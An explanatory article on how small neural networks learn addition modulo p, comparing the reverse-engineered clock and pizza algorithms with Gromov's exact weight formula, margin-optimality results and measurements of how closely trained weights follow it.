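# What exact weight solutions add to the interpretability of neural networks

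## Modular addition, small networks and reverse engineering

Training produces a neural network's weights, a long list of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most of this work is empirical reverse engineering, in which a researcher inspects a trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input), changes some of them, and infers an algorithm from what happens.

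For a handful of small tasks, one can also write down a formula for every weight of a network that solves the task, with an argument that the formula works. Such a formula is an exact weight solution, and trained networks come close to it on some tasks. The best-studied of these tasks is addition modulo p.

### Addition on a clock

Three hours after 10 o'clock, a clock shows 1. The clock adds modulo 12, which means that whole turns do not count. Addition modulo p does the same with the numbers 0 to p − 1, so 100 + 50 = 37 modulo 113. The clock sum can also be done with angles. The twelve hours sit 30 degrees apart on a circle, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is a turn of 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

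A network's inputs are one-hot vectors, which carry none of this geometry. With p = 5, the number 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with a single 1 in the position assigned to 2. This coding puts 2 no closer to 3 than to 0. The task is a table of p² entries (12,769 for p = 113), and the network has to fill in the entries left out of its training data.

The simplest network for modular addition has two layers. Each hidden neuron has p input weights for the first number and p for the second. Because the inputs are one-hot, multiplying them by the weights selects one weight from each set. The neuron adds these two weights and passes the sum through an activation function, such as squaring or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each neuron also has p output weights, one per possible answer. To compute an answer's score, called its logit, the network multiplies each neuron's value by its output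 weight for that answer and adds the results. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

The activation function is necessary because without it each logit would be the sum of one term that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, so the two numbers would never interact. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by training a two-layer ReLU network with p = 23 and then changing its activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring, but fell to 4.1%, about chance, when they removed the non-linearity.

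Much of the early work instead used a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer turns each symbol in a sequence into a vector, called its embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions, in proportions they compute from the symbols. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a two-layer network of the kind just described, transforms the vector at each position. A final matrix turns the last position's vector into logits.

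### Training and grokking

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answers. The experimenter trains the network on some of the p² pairs and tests it on the rest. Test accuracy is the share of these unseen pairs that the network gets right, and it distinguishes a network that can add from one that has memorised its examples.

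On these tasks, a network can fit its training data long before it generalises. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on such tables. In their best-known run, they used half of the table for division modulo 97 as training data. Accuracy on that half was near perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become near perfect. They named this late jump grokking. They also found that weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, helped networks generalise more than most other changes did. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. This was a hint about the algorithm, but such a plot does not show how the network uses the circle.

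### Writing a list as a sum of waves

The tool that turned the hint into an algorithm is the discrete Fourier transform. It rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus cosine waves. For odd p, the entry at position j is

x[j] = α₀ + α₁ cos(2πj/p + φ₁) + α₂ cos(2π·2j/p + φ₂) + …

with one wave for each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The frequency is the number of times the wave repeats over the p positions, the phase φ fixes where in its cycle it starts, and the magnitude α is its height. Higher frequencies add nothing, since at whole-number positions a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values as one of frequency k. The p numbers in the list become one constant, (p − 1)/2 magnitudes and (p − 1)/2 phases, which is again p numbers, so the rewriting loses nothing.

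Take the one-hot list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), with p = 5:

| Position j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 × cos(2πj/5) | 0.400 | 0.124 | −0.324 | −0.324 | 0.124 |
| 0.4 × cos(4πj/5) | 0.400 | −0.324 | 0.124 | 0.124 | −0.324 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The waves reinforce each other at position 0 and cancel everywhere else. Moving the 1 to position 1 changes only the phases, to −72 and −144 degrees, and leaves the magnitudes the same. A single spike therefore needs every frequency. The list (0, −0.95, −0.59, 0.59, 0.95) looks irregular but is a single wave with frequency 1 and phase 90 degrees.

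A neuron's input weights for one of the two numbers form such a list. If training had produced arbitrary weights, the transform would show some of every frequency, so one or a few dominant frequencies indicate a structure that needs explaining.

### A transformer taken apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that structure and worked out what it was for. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with p = 113, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). It memorised its examples early and reached near-perfect test accuracy after about 10,000 epochs.

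The algorithm they attribute to it is the clock, in trigonometric form. Write w for 2πk/113, where k is one of a few frequencies.

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which are points on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), through identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This step adds the angles.
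3. The output weights turn the result into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c. That wave reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these waves over the chosen frequencies.

One frequency would in principle be enough, since only the right answer scores exactly 1, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same error scores −0.990 with k = 35, so its total is low when the two waves are added. An error of 16 scores high on both (0.994 and 0.961), but adding a third frequency, 52, lowers its total. The sum of several waves has one tall peak, at the right answer, as in the table above.

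The first of four lines of evidence was periodicity throughout the network. The embedding matrix had noticeable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention patterns, neuron activations and logits repeated at the same frequencies.

The second concerned the matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits. It has 113 rows and 512 columns, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. If the algorithm is right, the MLP activations along those directions should behave like cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explain 93% to 98% of the activations' variance. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explain 95% of the variance in the logits, measured over all inputs and answers (about 1.4 million numbers).

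Third, Nanda and colleagues examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance.

The first three lines of evidence describe the network, but a good description can still miss what the network depends on. The fourth line of evidence therefore came from ablation, which involves deleting part of the network, or replacing it with what the explanation predicts, and measuring how the loss changes.

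| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The 433 neurons overwritten with their quadratic formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP activations cut down to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits stripped of everything but the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The rows where the loss drops show that the five frequencies suffice, but also that the trained network contains something more, which the explanation leaves out and which makes the network slightly worse.

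Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. Every network in the study that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of this algorithm, including networks with two layers and networks with p = 53 or p = 109.

Knowing the algorithm also helped explain much of grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured, throughout training, how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and how badly it did without them. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the wave circuit (the part of the network that carries out the algorithm) grew steadily while the test loss barely moved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could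 not, however, predict when this improvement would come. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives an example of the same order of events in two-layer networks. Networks trained with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40% still had usable phases in their weights, and idealised networks built from those phases scored 95.8%.

### What experiment left open

Barez and colleagues place this work among the early studies that extended circuit analysis to transformers, and it remains the standard example of successful reverse engineering. The claim in its abstract to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm holds up well for the algorithm as a whole, but there is a gap in step 2.

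The network has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention can do this because it multiplies one function of the inputs by another, and two of the four heads form such products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads only make the embeddings larger. On this account, the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the MLP, but a ReLU neuron only adds its inputs and cuts the sum off at zero. Nanda and colleagues show which waves enter the MLP and which ones the output weights extract from it, but not how a few hundred of these clipped sums turn the first into the second. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which later analyzed the MLP of a related network, argues that establishing what an MLP does by running it on every possible input is a null interpretation, because it gives no understanding of the MLP's inner working. This seems harsh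 on Nanda and colleagues' study as a whole, but fair as a remark about the MLP. The missing explanation is easy to overlook when all 12,769 inputs can be checked, but such a check is impossible with a realistic number of inputs.

Researchers can also settle on the wrong algorithm when they work from experiments. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with p = 59 and attention fixed at a constant value. The embeddings again formed circles, so a reader of the earlier work would have expected a clock. But the logits contained an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which the clock does not have, because these networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They also do badly on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the formula with the extra factor explained 99% of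 the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. That is a good enough fit that, without a rival formula to compare, researchers might have accepted the clock.

In the same year as the transformer study, Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gave an explicit formula for all the weights of a two-layer network that adds modulo p. By then, experiments on a more complicated network had already found cosines, frequencies and the trigonometric identity without a formula for the weights to guide them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes the question of which circuit a trained network contains from the question of why training produces that circuit. A proof that certain weights would work answers neither question by itself, which makes the formula look less useful still. It is therefore unclear so far what a formula for the weights adds when experiments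 can already find the algorithm.

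## An exact solution worked out in full

Gromov's formula applies to the two-layer network described above, with squaring as the activation function. Let n and m be the two numbers to add and q a candidate answer. Each neuron has one frequency k and three phases, and w again stands for 2πk/p. Its weights are

- cos(wn + φ₁) for the first number,
- cos(wm + φ₂) for the second number,
- cos(wq + φ₃) for the answer.

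Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for every neuron and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Together, the neurons use every frequency, and in a wide network many neurons share each frequency but have different phases. Showing that this construction works takes a little trigonometry and one fact about sums of waves.

### From a square to a peak

For a given pair of numbers, the neuron adds the two weights that its inputs select and squares the result. With A = wn + φ₁ and B = wm + φ₂, this gives

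(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The useful term is cos(A + B), because it depends on n + m. Squaring alone produces this term, in which the clock's angles are added. The other terms are by-products that the network has to remove.

The neuron then multiplies this value by its output weight for q, cos C, where C = wq + φ₃. A product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so each of the four waves splits in two, while the constant 1 becomes cos C. One neuron therefore contributes nine waves to the logit of q. The third column below gives the phase that remains in each wave when φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The last column gives the remaining phase for networks whose two input phases are also equal, which come up later.

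| Angle of the wave, without its phase | Height | Remaining phase | Remaining phase if φ₁ = φ₂ = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(n + m − q) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| w(n + m + q) | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ | 4φ |
| w(n − m − q) | ½ | −2φ₂ | −2φ |
| w(n − m + q) | ½ | 2φ₁ | 2φ |
| w(2n − q) | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ | 0 |
| w(2n + q) | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ | 4φ |
| w(2m − q) | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ | 0 |
| w(2m + q) | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ | 4φ |
| wq | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ | 2φ |

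In the third column, only the wave in n + m − q has no phase. Every neuron of frequency k therefore contributes the same ½ cos(w(n + m − q)), whatever its own phases are, and these contributions add up. The other eight waves start at a different point of their cycle in each neuron, so they mostly cancel over many neurons.

The last step is to add the surviving waves over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. At the right answer, n + m − q is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1 and the sum is (p − 1)/2. At any wrong answer, the sum is exactly −½. The waves reinforce and cancel in the same way as when they built a one-hot list in the previous section. All wrong answers get the same score because every frequency is present in equal strength, unlike in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which uses five frequencies.

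The waves with random phases don't cancel completely, so Gromov calls the solution approximate, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. In a network of 100 neurons, the aligned waves add up to 50 at the right answer, while 100 waves of the same height with random phases typically add up to 3.5 or so. With 10,000 neurons, the figures are 5,000 and about 35. The unwanted part grows with the square root of the width, while the wanted part grows in proportion to the width, so the ratio of unwanted to wanted falls from 7% to 0.7%. Gromov's plots of the formula for p = 97 still show weak false peaks at pairs where 2n, 2m or n − m equals the candidate answer.

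Once every frequency is present, extra width thus adds more copies of the same frequencies, with different phases, rather than new features. The copies serve to cancel each other's by-products.

### Making the cancellation exact

Random phases are convenient for the proof, but a network doesn't need them. Three copies of a wave, shifted by 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, add up to zero. Nine neurons per frequency are therefore enough, one for each choice of φ₁ and φ₂ from these three values. Each of the eight unwanted phases in the table contains φ₁ or φ₂ multiplied by a whole number not divisible by three, so its wave cancels when that variable takes its three values and the other stays fixed. The wanted wave doesn't depend on φ₁ or φ₂, so its nine copies add up to 9 × ½ = 4.5 times cos(w(n + m − q)).

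With p = 5 there are two frequencies, so the network has 18 neurons. These are its logits for 3 + 4, which is 2 modulo 5:

| Candidate answer q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron (frequency 1, both phases 0) | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| All nine neurons of frequency 1 | −3.64 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −3.64 |
| All nine neurons of frequency 2 | 1.39 | −3.64 | 4.50 | −3.64 | 1.39 |
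| All 18 neurons | −2.25 | −2.25 | 9 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The single neuron in the first row gives the highest logit to 0, which is wrong. Nine neurons of one frequency produce a clean wave that peaks at the correct answer, 2, and adding the second frequency makes the logits equal for every answer except 2. The margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, is 11.25 for all 25 pairs.

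In this calculation, only the number of frequencies is specific to p = 5. For any odd p, nine neurons per frequency give a margin of 9p/4. For p = 113, this requires 504 neurons, slightly fewer than the 512 MLP neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction of this kind with eight neurons per frequency, or about 4p in all when p is odd. Its phases are quarter turns, so the weights are plain sines and cosines, some with a minus sign. One neuron computes (x + y)² and another (x − y)², with x = cos(wn) and y = cos(wm). Output weights of opposite sign subtract one from the other, which leaves 4xy, so the network multiplies two cosines using only addition and squaring. Two such products give cos(w(n + m)) and two more give sin(w(n + m)). This supplies the step that experiments on the transformer's ReLU neurons had left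 unexplained, though only for neurons that square.

### One set of input weights instead of two

Addition is symmetric, so giving each neuron separate weights for the two numbers seems wasteful. In the networks that He and colleagues study, each neuron uses the same weights for both numbers. The two input phases are therefore equal, and the output phase is twice the input phase.

In the last column of the table, three waves no longer contain the phase φ: the wanted one, and the waves in 2n − q and 2m − q, which have half its height. No choice of φ can therefore cancel the two unwanted waves. After summing over the frequencies, the logits have a full peak at n + m and false peaks of half that height at 2n and 2m. He and colleagues call the result a flawed indicator function, since an indicator function would be 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere.

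In the example with p = 5, if each frequency has nine neurons with evenly spaced phases, the logits for 3 + 4 become −4.5, 1.125, 6.75, 1.125 and −4.5. The false peaks are at 1 and 3, which are twice 3 and twice 4 modulo 5. The true peak is 11.25 above the lowest logits, and the false ones are 5.625 above them. The network still answers correctly, but its margin on this pair is half what it was. When the two numbers are equal, all three peaks fall on the same answer and the margin is 22.5, so it is now much larger for some sums than for others. He and colleagues prove that this variation does not matter for the final probabilities if the weights are large enough, because converting logits into probabilities magnifies the gap.

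The three surviving waves combine into cos(w(n + m − q)) · cos²(w(n − m)/2). The second factor closely resembles |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the extra factor that Zhong and colleagues found by experiment. In the exact solution, the squared factor follows from φ₁ = φ₂, and it disappears when a network with two sets of weights spreads φ₁ and φ₂ independently.

### Which tasks the formula covers

The derivation uses n only through the angle wn, so Gromov can replace n with any function f₁(n) and m with any function f₂(m). The same proof then gives weights for every task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) mod p. For n² + m², the weight at position n becomes cos(wn² + φ₁), and the output weights stay the same.

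The formula still works when a further function F is applied to the sum, as long as F is invertible, because F then only relabels the answers. If F is not invertible, the formula loses accuracy. Gromov's example is (n + m)². Most possible answers have two square roots, and the formula can use only one of them, so its accuracy is about 51%. A network trained on the same task had a peak for each root.

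Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although networks learn it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) supplied one, using an old trick from number theory. For any prime p, there is a number g whose powers run through all the non-zero residues. For p = 5, g = 2 works, since 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. The exponents act as logarithms, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. To compute 3 × 4, add the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which equals 12 modulo 5. Gromov's generalisation did not include this case because the exponents add modulo p − 1, not modulo p. The weights are cosines of the logarithms, with p − 1 in place of p. Zero has no logarithm, so a separate neuron handles it.

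The same work gives a formula for sums of more than two numbers. It uses a higher power as the activation function (the fourth power for four numbers), and the width it needs appears to grow exponentially with the number of terms, because a higher power creates many more by-products to cancel.

The choice of activation function is a more serious restriction. Gromov found numerically that his weights also work with ReLU and other functions in a wider network, but he had no proof. There is some reason to expect this for ReLU, since ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. He and colleagues point out that with evenly spread phases the x parts cancel across the network, leaving |x|, which is symmetric like the square. Trained ReLU networks develop a similar periodic pattern, but Liu and Lu (2026) write in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that "there is no explicit solution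 for them".

### Four meanings of "exact"

When a paper offers exact weights for a task, it may be making any of four claims:

- The weights solve the task, in that the right answer gets the highest logit on every input.
- They solve it with zero error, in that every output equals its target.
- They are optimal, in that no other weights do better by a stated criterion.
- Trained networks have these weights.

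The first claim can be made for Gromov's formula if the network is wide enough, and for the 18-neuron network. But the 18-neuron network outputs 9 for the right answer and −2.25 for the others, while the targets are 1 and 0. A nineteenth neuron with constant weights can add 2.25 to every logit, and dividing all output weights by 11.25 then gives exactly 1 and 0. The loss is then zero if it is the squared distance from the targets, as in Gromov's training runs. If the loss depends on probabilities, as in most other work on this task, no finite weights reach zero, because a wider gap between the logits always lowers the loss further.

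Optimality needs a criterion, and the best-known result of this kind uses the margin. Doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight, since each term in a logit is a product of three weights, so a comparison of margins is only fair between networks of equal size. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, measure size as follows: take the Euclidean length of each neuron's list of 3p weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root. Their theorem concerns networks with squared activation, at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a prime p greater than 2. Among all such networks of size at most 1, the largest possible margin on the worst input is

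√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In any network that satisfies the criterion, the three lists of weights in each neuron are cosines with the same frequency and amplitude, and their phases satisfy φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also occurs in at least one neuron. The criterion therefore implies the cosines and the phase condition that Gromov had put in by hand. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers.

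For p = 5, the largest margin a network of size 1 can have is 0.0304. The 18-neuron network attains it, since its margin of 11.25 becomes 0.0304 when the network is scaled down to size 1. The 19-neuron version has a smaller margin at that size, because the extra neuron increases the network's size without increasing its margin. No network of this type can have both the largest margin and zero squared error. A cosine sums to zero over all p positions, so the logits of a maximum-margin network sum to zero for any input, while the targets sum to one.

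The two properties in the theorem do not guarantee a working network either, because the phases must also cancel the by-products. For example, a network for p = 5 with two neurons, one of each frequency, and all phases at 0 has both properties but outputs 0 for 3 + 4.

None of this establishes the fourth claim, because weights can solve the task without containing any waves. One such network has p² neurons, one for each entry in the addition table. The neuron for the entry (a, b) has input weight 1 at a and at b, output weight 1 at the answer a + b, and zeros elsewhere. It outputs (1 + 1)² = 4 on its own entry and 1 on other entries in its row or column. The right answer therefore gets a logit of 4, and each wrong answer gets 1 + 1 = 2. A constant neuron and a rescaling turn these into 1 and 0, so this network has zero squared error too. But it is only a look-up table, and the same construction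 works for any table in which each answer occurs once in every row and column, whether or not the table follows a simple rule. Setting the output weights for entries missing from the training data requires answers that the data do not contain, so a network that learns from half the table and then gets the other half right must have learned something else.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* combines multiplication and addition networks to build networks for arbitrary polynomials modulo p. This shows that solving weights exist even for some polynomials that nobody has seen a standard network learn through training. On n³ + nm² + m, for example, Gromov never got a trained network above 1% accuracy on unseen pairs, even with 90% of the table as training data.

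Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem to argue from optimality to training. By that theorem, the weights that minimise the loss plus a small penalty on size approach the largest margin as the penalty goes to zero. Training may not reach those weights, however, and the result also depends on the penalty. Theirs is chosen to match the way the logits scale, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Networks trained with their penalty and a squared activation approached the predicted margin, but with ReLU and ordinary weight decay the neurons were only nearly single-frequency.

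Other networks depart further from the optimum. The theorem requires every frequency, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used between three and five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plots the margins of trained networks with one hidden layer and a trainable embedding against the number of frequencies each had learned. Networks that had learned more frequencies had larger margins, so many of these networks had stopped at a smaller margin than others reached. These results do not contradict the theorem, because it covers a different architecture, but they show that the optimal weights for one architecture can be a poor guide to what training produces in similar ones.

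Different sets of weights can reach the largest margin. For example, adding 10 degrees to every φ₁ and every φ₃ in the 18-neuron network changes nearly all its weights but none of its logits. The theorem therefore determines only a family of solutions, and a trained network could at best be one member of it.

This may explain a disagreement in the literature. Gromov writes that gradient descent finds a solution very close to his. Mohamadi and colleagues, who build on his formula, note that this "did not seem to be the case in our experience". If Gromov means the formula with independent random phases, his results count against the claim, since his trained networks reach perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula does. He suggests this is because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better. If he means one cosine per neuron, with phases that add up, the claim is weaker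 and more plausible, and measurements on trained weights can test it.

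## How far trained networks follow the formula

Gromov's formula shows that certain weights add modulo p. To conclude that a trained network adds in the same way, one needs four premises about that network:

- In each neuron, the three lists of weights are single waves of the same frequency.
- The phases of each neuron add up, so that φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.
- Among neurons of the same frequency, phases and wave heights balance, so that the by-products cancel.
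- The right answers do not come from the residual, meaning everything in the trained network that the formula leaves out.

One can test the premises about frequency, phase and balance by measuring the weights, but testing the premise about the residual requires changing the network and checking whether it still adds.

### One wave per list

A trained list of weights is never a perfect wave, so the test has to measure how close it comes. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) uses the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from physics that Gromov had already applied to this task. The calculation takes the Fourier transform of the list, squares the size of each coefficient and divides each square by the sum of the squares, which gives shares that add up to 1. The IPR is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1/p when all p coefficients are equally large and 1 when only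 one is nonzero.

The table shows this calculation for p = 5. In its usual complex form, the transform has one coefficient for each frequency from 0 (the constant) to 4. Frequencies 1 and 4 describe the same wave, as do 2 and 3, so each wave has two equal coefficients.

| List of weights | Shares of frequencies 0 to 4 | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 |
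| Single wave: (0, −0.95, −0.59, 0.59, 0.95) | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Wave of frequency 1 with a tenth of the total in frequency 2 | 0, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.41 |

A perfect wave scores 0.5 here, not 1, and other versions of the transform give other values, so the useful comparison is with the exact formula's score. Gromov made this comparison for p = 97. The average IPR rose throughout training, faster once the network began to generalise, and levelled off below the formula's value. He attributes the gap to noise in the weights, and it shrank with more data and longer training.

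Doshi and colleagues tested whether the wave-like neurons are the ones that add. They trained networks with 500 neurons and squared activation on half of the table for p = 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned the wrong labels and still got nearly all unseen pairs right. Its neurons fell into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. When neurons were deleted one at a time, starting from the lowest IPR, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but kept its accuracy on unseen pairs. Starting from the highest IPR had the opposite effect. In these networks, then, much of the residual consists of whole neurons that memorise and are not needed for addition.

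### Why single waves are not enough

Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that trained networks' weights are roughly single-frequency, not that the networks follow his formula. They argue that a network with such weights could be using a different algorithm.

A small change to the 18-neuron network for p = 5 from the previous section supports their point. If the input weights stay the same but φ₃ is set to φ₁ − φ₂ instead of φ₁ + φ₂, the wave in n − m − q becomes the one without a phase, and the other eight cancel. The network now subtracts. For the inputs 3 and 4, it gives a logit of 9 to the answer 4, which is 3 − 4 modulo 5, and −2.25 to every other answer. Yet every list is still a perfect wave, every neuron still has a single frequency, and the IPR has not changed.

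So the phases, rather than the frequencies alone, determine which task the network solves. Gromov had measured the phases too. His histograms of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ over the neurons of trained networks peak strongly at 0, where a network that subtracts would have no peak. The peak is sharper with AdamW, a common training method that includes weight decay, than with plain gradient descent. Yip and colleagues therefore understate his evidence.

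Gromov also has some evidence of cancellation. He plotted one logit of a trained network for all pairs of inputs, and its Fourier transform has only the peaks for n + m, without the weak false peaks that the formula produces with random phases. This fits the smaller width at which his trained networks reach perfect accuracy. The random phases therefore appear to be the part of the formula that trained networks do not follow. However, Gromov did not replace the trained weights with the fitted waves and check that the network still works, so the objection holds on that point.

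### Balance across neurons

He and colleagues measured balance directly in a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each with the same weights for both numbers. They trained it on the whole table, leaving no unseen pairs for it to generalise to. Every neuron had a single dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. When they plotted each neuron's output phase against twice its input phase, the points lay along the diagonal. The waves had nearly the same height in all neurons.

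In the formula, when both numbers share their weights, the by-products that can cancel contain 2φ or 4φ. For them to cancel, the cosines and sines of 2φ and 4φ must average to zero within each frequency. He and colleagues computed these averages for φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ in one frequency group, and all were close to zero.

Their experiment with other activation functions supports the same account. If the phases balance, the odd part of the activation function (the part that changes sign with its input) contributes nothing, so any function with a suitable even part should work. The trained network kept 100% accuracy when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the fourth power or the exponential function, none of which had been used in training. With the cube, which has no even part, accuracy fell to 3.6%.

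A single well-behaved network could be a lucky case. Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers with p = 59, ReLU and constant attention, which differed only in their random starting weights and their choice of training pairs. In the one they studied most closely, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input to most neurons. The others follow the pattern less uniformly:

| Property | Networks that have it |
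|---|---|
| Input and output frequencies match in every neuron | 100 of 151 |
| They match in all but a few (fewer than 10 of 512) | a further 27 |
| Output phase is close to twice the input phase at every main frequency | 78 of the 100 |
| Phases are roughly evenly spaced | 54 of the 100 |

The test for even spacing is also lenient. It requires the average gap between neighbouring phases to be larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, and the two are about equal for independent random phases. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the average gap at one frequency is 0.054 radians and the standard deviation is 0.049, so the phases are hardly more even than random ones. "Evenly spread" describes the phases in He and colleagues' network well, but describes those in this network only loosely.

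*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* ran the replacement test that Gromov's study lacked. It fitted a wave in a plus a wave in b to each neuron's input, replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, and measured accuracy again. In multilayer perceptrons with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% for most training settings. In transformers, this simple form worked well only for the first MLP layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. A few neurons in very wide networks had half-integer frequencies, which Gromov's formula does not allow.

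A test of this kind is necessary because a network can contain the waves without using them effectively. This happened in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* with the networks trained on mostly wrong labels.

There is therefore a good answer to Yip and colleagues' objection for ReLU perceptrons and for the first MLP layer of transformers, though the test replaced only the inputs to the neurons and not their output weights. For the squared-activation networks that Gromov studied, the evidence is the phase histograms, the plotted logit and the deletion of neurons, which together make it likely that the networks follow the formula, up to the choice of phases.

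### The clock and the pizza

A close fit is weaker evidence when a rival formula fits almost as well. For transformers, Zhong and colleagues describe two candidates, which differ in what each frequency contributes to the logit of an answer c:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place the numbers on a circle and give the correct answer the highest score. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the inputs a and b, so it has to multiply functions of a by functions of b. The Pizza algorithm needs only addition because it uses the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle.

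A clock face shows why the midpoint is enough to determine the sum. The hours 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, close to the rim. Both pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines are the slices of the pizza. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows cos 2t.

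The midpoint also explains the errors on nearly opposite points. The pairs (12, 6) and (3, 9) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. For odd p, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and frequency 1, the pizza wave for two numbers 29 apart has a height of only 0.03, while the clock wave always has a height of 1.

Zhong and colleagues derived several tests from these differences. One test compares a logit's response to a small change in the embedding of a with its response to a small change in the embedding of b. A pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same and their similarity is 1. A clock multiplies the embeddings, so the responses generally differ. Another test, distance irrelevance, takes the logits of the right answers and divides their average spread among pairs with the same a − b by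 their spread over all pairs. The result is 0 if these logits depend only on a − b, as they would in a single pizza. A third test removes everything from the embeddings except a few circles.

| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two responses | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

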